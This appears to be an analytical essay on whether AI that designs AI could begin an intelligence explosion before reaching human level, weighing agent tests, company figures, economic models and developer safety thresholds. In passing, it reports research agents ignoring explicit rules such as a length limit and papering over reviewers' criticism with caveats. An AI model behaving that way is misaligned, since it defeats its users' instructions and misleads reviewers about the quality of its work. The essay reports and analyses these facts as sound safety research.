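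But an automatic score isn't always enough. In October 2026, the independent research institute Epoch AI published early results from a test called InnovationEval (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to discover a training technique that was new to them and improved a model as much as one that humans had described in a recent paper. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and the agents' models had never seen the paper. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gains.

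Success is easy to measure in this test, so the lack of a score can't explain why the agents failed. A more likely explanation is that the test required a good idea that was not already in the literature, whereas the literature had many methods for reducing deception or flattery. However, the test covers only one technique, and it sets a high bar because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded. Most human researchers who set out to invent a training technique wouldn't match it either.

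### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer a research question without a numerical score to measure their progress. They obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access to write a paper good enough for such a conference. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

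The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so their initial ideas were not the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated, then presented the negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although they had days left and finished having spent less than half of their budget for model use. They also ignored explicit rules, such as the limit on the paper's length.

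The agents couldn't produce a paper that passed AI review, even though the reviewers judged their drafts reasonably well. The agents submitted drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents needed to do better experiments, but they responded by adding caveats to the paper. A hundred more copies of the agent would help only if some of them reacted differently to the same criticism.

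To check whether the model or software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Nearly all the same failures occurred. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The standard was high too, and an agent that can't write a NeurIPS paper in six days may still do better than many people who work in AI. NeurIPS decisions are also inconsistent. When two committees reviewed the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But the reviewers did not consider the two AI-written papers borderline, and they were confident in their judgements.

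Other tests give a more favourable impression. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that does everything from choosing an idea to reviewing its own manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a conference workshop. But the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that only one of the system's three manuscripts reached the required score. That is fewer than one would expect from three average submissions, although three is too few to conclude much.

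A much larger trial ended in November 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Nearly 1,000 AI agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, where they wrote 936 studies, criticised one another's plans and withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong. Two AI judges then scored 202 of the studies and comparable human papers without being told which were which.

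| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Evidence supports the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents were well ahead on rigour but slightly behind on saying something new or important. They often picked familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, even though people had already chosen the general directions. AI judges may also favour papers written by AI, which would mean the agents were less far ahead on rigour and further behind on novelty than they appear.

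*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of research on making AI safe are so hard to judge that people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors. If so, agents might produce increasingly convincing papers without making much progress or reviewers noticing the problem. The authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study could tell that the agents had failed, but they had already spent months on the question themselves.

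### Figures from inside the companies

AI companies know much more than outsiders about how agents perform in everyday research. But they also decide what to count, and often use their own models to count it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was then running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. However, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

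The definition is therefore less demanding than it may sound. A human intern who could handle a task of several days, but usually needed help with a one-day task, would be fairly ordinary. The announcement is good evidence that agents do useful research at OpenAI, but not that they could do it alone.

A second *Research acceleration* (2026) post from OpenAI, subtitled "The jagged frontier" and published in November, measured how often agents succeeded without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The models probably improved a good deal in that time, but OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

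The success rates for different kinds of work suggest that agents have weaknesses in engineering as well as in judgement. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The rate was lowest, at 25 per cent, for writing the software that runs finished models.

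Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no trouble with engineering, but they were writing code for their own small experiments. A company's software has to work with systems that thousands of other programs depend on, and a mistake can be expensive. So the agents' programming skill also varies with the setting, and the record speed-ups on a small training program may be weak evidence of how well an agent could maintain the software for a large one.

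OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. According to Infobae, those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety still credited people with every idea they named.

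This is only what a few employees remember, and making a useful suggestion in a conversation with an expert is a much smaller achievement than having an idea and developing it alone. But such suggestions are the kind of contribution that agents failed to make in InnovationEval. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to check closely.

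Anthropic has tested one element of taste, knowing what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome judged whether each model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

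Anthropic selected moments at which the researcher could have done better, so it doesn't claim that these figures fairly compare the judgement of models and people. Even at those moments, Mythos Preview failed to improve on the researcher about a third of the time. The improvement from one model to the other is more informative, although each percentage has a standard error of about four points and the judge is a model from the same family as the two being judged.

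The broadest figure of this kind is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, AI "leads" and can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at the "collaborates" level or above. None was at the highest level, where the AI would also have to identify the problem and put the solution into use without a person.

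The word "leads" is a little misleading, since the person still sets the task and can reject the result. How Anthropic produced the ratings is a bigger concern. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from work records. Claude then studied how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and another Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the second model may well make the same mistake. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise in six months, so the rise is more believable than the 26 per cent figure itself. Until outsiders check the ratings, that figure is best treated as an estimate by an interested party.

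### Specialist, crowd or outmatched designer

Current models outdo experts at certain parts of AI design, such as speeding up a small training program, but an AI that specializes in AI design has to match experts at all of it. No independent test has found a model that does. The two tests that come closest to measuring this, by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, found that the agents fell well short of that standard.

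The evidence fits a crowd better, as long as the problem has a sound automatic score. In one study, Anthropic's agents needed ten times as many hours as the human researchers. In another, they needed about 150 attempts at each problem. They got better results in both. Agents' time is cheap enough for this to make sense, though it isn't always very cheap. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

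On problems without such a score, or where progress requires a new idea, the same agents look more like outmatched designers. Extra copies don't seem to help much on these problems, since nearly 1,000 agents on alphaXiv still produced less novel work than people did. This might already be out of date for the best models, because Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released two stronger models.

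These descriptions apply to agents working alone, but AI companies always use agents alongside people, who still choose the direction and supply most of the ideas. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a model that produced a better successor by itself, so there is no public evidence that any model has reached the takeoff point unaided.

Like System A in the invented example, the 2026 models are better at writing code than at choosing experiments and judging results. But System A was bad at nearly everything outside research, while the 2026 models are good at a very wide range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. Some of the models' clearest weaknesses are in AI research.

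Language models probably still fall well short of people on a substantial share of cognitive tasks, because most skilled jobs involve some long projects in which someone has to decide what is worth doing and notice when it isn't working. The label "subhuman" therefore still fits, but it is now misleading. On present evidence, AI could match people at most other cognitive tasks before it can design a better AI on its own. People who argue that AI could start designing better AI while still below human level usually imagine the opposite order, in which it designs AI brilliantly before it can cope with everyday life.

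## Whether missing abilities hold back the whole research process

The AI agents of 2026 could do some parts of AI research much faster than people and other parts badly or not at all. The main practical objection to starting with an AI less intelligent than humans is that research needs all of its parts, so an AI with a few serious weaknesses might do little to speed up the whole process, however good it is at the rest.

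A missing ability holds back AI research only if the research depends on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. In its model, only the narrow capabilities drive the feedback loop. An AI's inability to follow a film doesn't make it worse at AI research, but it may be much worse if it can't tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one.

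### Weak links

The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. According to what engineers now call Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and an AI can do 90 of those hours' work 50 times faster. The 90 hours shrink to 1.8, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 11.8 hours and runs about 8.5 times as fast. If the AI can do 99 of the hours' work, the project takes about 3 hours and runs about 34 times as fast.

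In the first case, the people's 10 hours make up 85 per cent of the time the work still takes. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't raise it above 10 if the people's part still took 10 hours. Halving the people's part instead would raise the speed-up from 8.5 to 14.7. Economists call a part that holds back the rest in this way a weak link.

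An AI working alone is in a worse position than one working with people. If a project takes people 100 hours, and the AI does 90 per cent of the work 50 times faster than they do but takes ten times as long over the rest, it needs 101.8 hours. If it can't do the remaining 10 per cent at all, it can't finish the project.

Weak links can also occur inside the AI system that the research is meant to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computation, making one ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 per cent of the original, and a further tenfold gain cuts it only to 50.5 per cent. They expect "growth spurts" that stall when the unimproved part accounts for most of the computation. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that already runs at half of the hardware's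 full efficiency can at most double in speed.

But Amdahl's law assumes that the proportions of the work stay the same, and researchers can change them. If writing code takes almost no time, they can try more variants and spend less time deciding which to try. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. When σ is between zero and one, extra work on some tasks helps, but the scarce tasks still limit total output.

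Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and its labour is unlimited, total research is at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
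| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

The column for σ = 0 contains Amdahl's limits. The value 0.61 is Tadepalli's baseline, which he takes from an Epoch AI model of automation. The gains are smaller with a realistic amount of AI labour. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, supplies 50 times as much labour as the people do, and σ is 0.5, research runs about 38 times as fast, which is still far above Amdahl's limit of 10. Tadepalli allows σ to range from 0 to 0.83 because the evidence comes mostly from other parts of the economy. Being unable to do a tenth of research tasks could therefore be a severe constraint or a mild one.

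### Choosing problems and judging results

Choosing a project takes few hours, but a bad choice wastes all the hours spent on the project. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this, because it assumes that work done faster is just as useful as it was before. If an AI does research 8.5 times as fast as people but picks worthwhile projects only a tenth as often, it produces only 85% as much useful research as they do.

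Using more AIs probably can't make up for a missing ability. Most economic models of research add all the labour into a single total. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, extra copies can't replace an ability that the AI lacks, but many poor attempts at a task it can do still count for as much as a few good ones. His objection is therefore a problem for a crowd of mediocre designers only if good research requires something that none of them can do.

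Longer thinking may help more than extra copies. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the "research taste" of AI systems and human experts in choosing and interpreting experiments. It measures taste with a compute multiplier, which is roughly how much more a researcher gets out of a given amount of computation. The paper tested Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a fourth setting that kept it thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose with the amount it wrote. The result covers only one model on one set of tasks, but it suggests that a laboratory can improve a model's research taste somewhat by using more computation.

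Judging results can also hold back the whole process. If people have to check everything, and checking takes a tenth of the time they once needed to do the work, research can become at most ten times faster, however many agents there are. The laboratory could skip some checks, but then it would accept more bad ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes more, as in designing new architectures.

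These limits also assume that everyone whose work the AI takes over can move to the work that remains. Suppose choosing problems is 10 per cent of research, AI does everything else, and σ is zero. If the whole staff can choose problems well, research can speed up by up to tenfold. If only a fifth can, the limit is twofold.

### Computation for experiments

Even an AI with every research ability would have to test its ideas, and the number of chips limits how many tests it can run. More thinking might replace some of these tests by helping the AI choose better ones or learn more from small ones, but it might not if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

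Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure this. Their σ is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation, not between tasks. If σ is above one, each can substitute for the other, and an explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below one, computation limits research effort, and an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

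One study looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between labour and computation from 2014 to 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of computation, so the size of the companies' shift towards computation should indicate how easily it replaces labour, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the basic version of the analysis, σ is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second version replaces raw computation with the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, since these get more expensive as the models grow. In that version, σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

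Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation that year, and final training runs 10 per cent. The elasticity wouldn't change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

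The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to get larger as models do. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from the limited data that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if they do. But they also point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that more research might improve these methods.

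Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size. It doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better algorithms also make the leading model effectively larger, and experiments have to grow with it.

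Another difficulty is that many improvements help only at large scale. Tadepalli reports an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues of a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model training between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of computation. An AI with a fixed stock of chips might therefore find good algorithms that help little until it gets more chips. Scarce chips also hurt a weak designer most, because it has to test so many ideas.

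Training time is also a limit. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. At three months per generation, the eight generations in the earlier example, which go from half of human ability to just above it, would take two years even if the AI did all its thinking instantly. Developers could shorten this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

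A shortage of data may limit AI design less than other abilities. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers quickly. An AI can often test changes to AI systems in a similar way, but in biology it may have to wait for slow, noisy experiments. AI could therefore get much better at AI design while its other weaknesses remain.

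### When a software loop sustains itself

Suppose AI can do all of the research and the hardware stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

Eth and Davidson use a quantity called the returns to research, r, which measures how much software efficiency improves when research inputs double. If efficiency doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

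To see why, suppose the total research effort so far doubles in one year. Doubling it again takes twice as much work. If r is 1, there are also twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes another year. The table extends this example to other values of r, assuming the workforce grows only at the end of each round.

| Returns (r) | Second round | Tenth round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
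| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 years | 16 days | 3.3 years |

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. In a less formal analysis, the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins contributed to the drop. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency, and conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

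Tadepalli compares their result with several others, including Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1–4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
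| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values for r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between about 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

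Tadepalli's figure shows how much these estimates depend on their inputs. He divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, by the growth of the research workforce, 0.86. The 0.92 combines four estimates ranging from 0.09, which would make r about 0.1, to 1.17, which would make it about 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that don't depend on scale, so the uncertainty about computation affects this calculation as well.

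All of this assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do some of it, Tadepalli finds that the loop must meet a second condition, which is that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks fast enough. He estimates how fast it shrinks from METR's time horizons. On his baseline assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence.

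Taken at face value, these results suggest that missing abilities are less likely than slow gains in efficiency to stop the loop. But the method assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and no longer ones, which puts all research tasks on a single scale of difficulty. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed with days left. If their problem was poor judgement, a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks won't necessarily solve it. Tadepalli's model also leaves out computation for experiments.

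### People and AI in one loop

An AI's weaknesses matter less if people make up for them. The AI that took 101.8 hours to finish a project alone could finish it in 11.8 hours if people did the part it was bad at. So a team of people and AI can be above the takeoff point, and keep producing better AI, even if the AI alone is well below it.

This loop could keep accelerating even if AI never took over all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always require people, and the number of people never grows. Progress still accelerates without limit if both of his conditions hold. An explosion would then not require an AI that matches people at every part of AI research.

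However, the AI's gaps have to keep shrinking. If it can only ever do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is zero, the team can never do more than ten times the research the people could do alone. Progress then eventually slows again as ideas get harder to find. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, and some of that research might give the AI the abilities it lacks.

If the people in a team of humans and AIs choose the problems and judge the results, they may supply most of the team's ability to improve on itself. If such a team repeatedly improved its AI, that would therefore be good evidence that an intelligence explosion could begin before AI reaches human level, but weak evidence that an AI with poor judgement could start one by itself.

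### Machines that already help to improve machines

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that mixed loops are not new. People have always used their best tools to build better ones, and computer programs have long done calculations for designers that no human could do. Superhuman abilities therefore already help create superhuman abilities, and this has led to continued growth without an abrupt explosion.

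Vinding cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who wrote in 2010 that Intel was already a kind of self-improving superintelligence. Intel's engineers used computers to design chips, and the new chips made those computers faster, so the computers could run better simulations and do more of the design work. Yet Intel's growth, like that of most large technology companies, had slowed as the company got bigger. Naam concluded that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because negative feedback usually appears too.

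Chan and colleagues accept that earlier technologies had such loops, but they think AI may differ in how much of the work it does. By Amdahl's law, if design software does 30 per cent of the work of designing a chip, making the software infinitely fast speeds up the whole design process by a factor of only 1.4. At 90 per cent the factor would be 10, and at 99 per cent it would be 100. The history of chip design is what we would expect when machines do a small share of the work, so we can learn little from it about what happens when they do nearly all of it.

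The same arithmetic supports Vinding's doubt that there will be a sharp change at a particular point. The maximum possible speed-up rises smoothly with the share of work that machines do, but very steeply as that share nears 100 per cent. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the maximum, just as going from 0 to 50 per cent does. Someone who watched only the percentage might see steady progress and then be surprised by how fast research became.

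Vinding also argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. Further progress would then depend on growth of the whole economy. Eth and Davidson would reply that software can improve a good deal on existing hardware. Both views can be right, because an explosion in software could carry AI well past human level and still run into physical limits later. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions usually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows at what point this would happen in automated AI research.

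### How strong the feedback was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop was. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. They estimated that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

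The observed gain was smaller than the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers believed that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

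Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the effect, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point. Research also depends on computation, which doesn't become more productive just because the engineers do. Staff account for about a third of the cost of developing leading models, by one estimate. If that share measures how much labour contributes to research, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research output only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point.

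However, these are averages over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. A better estimate would require figures that the companies haven't published, particularly how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and running AI agents.

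AI can still speed up research considerably when the loop is below this threshold. The threshold concerns whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, but both have been growing. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment that pay for more staff and chips, so the actual loop includes the companies' budgets as well as their software.

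## What the answer changes for safety thresholds

Several AI companies have published rules that require stronger safeguards, or a halt, once their models reach certain abilities. If the start of an intelligence explosion depends on the ability to design AI, general human-level AI is a poor trigger for such a rule. It could come too late, because a model specialized in AI design might pass the takeoff point while still failing at much of what people do every day. It could also trigger the rule unnecessarily, because a model could match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and so count as human-level, but still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment. Such a model may need safeguards for other reasons, such as its skill at breaking into computers, but it wouldn't be about to start improving itself.

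### How developers define their thresholds

Three leading developers avoid this mistake by basing their thresholds on AI research instead of general intelligence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and amended it three times by the end of May. The policy now has two alternative conditions, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, has separate levels for accelerating and automating machine-learning research.

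| Threshold | What it takes | What it names | Has the developer said it was reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A human role | Not announced |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Full automation, shown by a human role or a speed-up | Not announced |
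| Anthropic, replacement | A model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | A degree of automation | No |
| Anthropic, pace | Two years' progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain | A speed-up | Yes, in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the AI makes AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | A speed-up | Not for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
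| Google DeepMind, automation | The AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | A degree of automation | Not for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

At High, OpenAI requires tighter security controls. At Critical, it requires a halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex below High in February 2026. The "automated research intern" it announced in September sounds closer to High, but an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, so these rules may soon change.

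Anthropic also used to define its threshold by a human role, as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Such judgements are difficult when a model does some of a junior researcher's tasks far better than any junior researcher and others badly.

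The current policy measures the pace of progress instead. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities, which can differ greatly from researchers' productivity. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

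On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold for pace. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that both can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes. The observed doubling is uncertain, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, because METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

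A test of whether AI can replace the whole research staff would miss a mixed loop, because people and AI together can be above the takeoff point while the AI alone fails the test. Measuring the speed-up captures what they achieve together, but it also picks up the effects of extra chips and staff, so somebody has to work out how much of the gain comes from AI. Research could also double in pace without reaching the takeoff point, since there would be no explosion if AI never sped it up further. Anthropic therefore also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

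The cost condition can also delay a threshold. An AI that could replace every researcher at ten times their cost wouldn't count as a replacement. But if the cost of running a model of a given quality halves every 3.6 months, as it has in recent years by one estimate, the same AI would meet the condition about a year later.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical level would take effect too late, after about three years' worth of progress. The arithmetic is roughly right, since six months at five times the 2024 pace equals two and a half years at the 2024 pace. OpenAI could act sooner if it recognised a superhuman research scientist, but the post also criticises the company for certifying itself and not defining a "generational improvement". It proposes instead that an independent body call a halt when METR's time horizon passes two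 months. METR could not reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview beyond 16 hours, about a twentieth of that threshold, so someone would first have to build a much harder set of tasks.

### Triggers that don't measure AI research

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants a more general measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that tracking how much research AI has automated could miss a sudden change in the design of pretraining algorithms. Progress there could speed up sharply while people still did much of the other research. As a precedent, he cites mathematics, where OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results after one upgrade. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

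Pachocki proposes a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below some value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for the model that did so well at mathematics. Applying the limit wouldn't require deciding whether a model is human-level. But Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure gains from reasoning step by step, which can be large. A model that specializes in designing AI could therefore get much better at it without any change in its perplexity, and so without reaching the limit.

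Another option is to limit the speed of the loop wherever it starts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

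If each generation must wait for the last, a 14-day delay allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day delay allows four. With gains of 10 per cent per generation, design ability could rise about twelvefold in a year under the shorter delay but less than 50 per cent under the longer one. These are upper limits, since training also takes time. The delay does not limit the size of each gain, and developers might avoid it by continually updating one model instead of releasing new ones.

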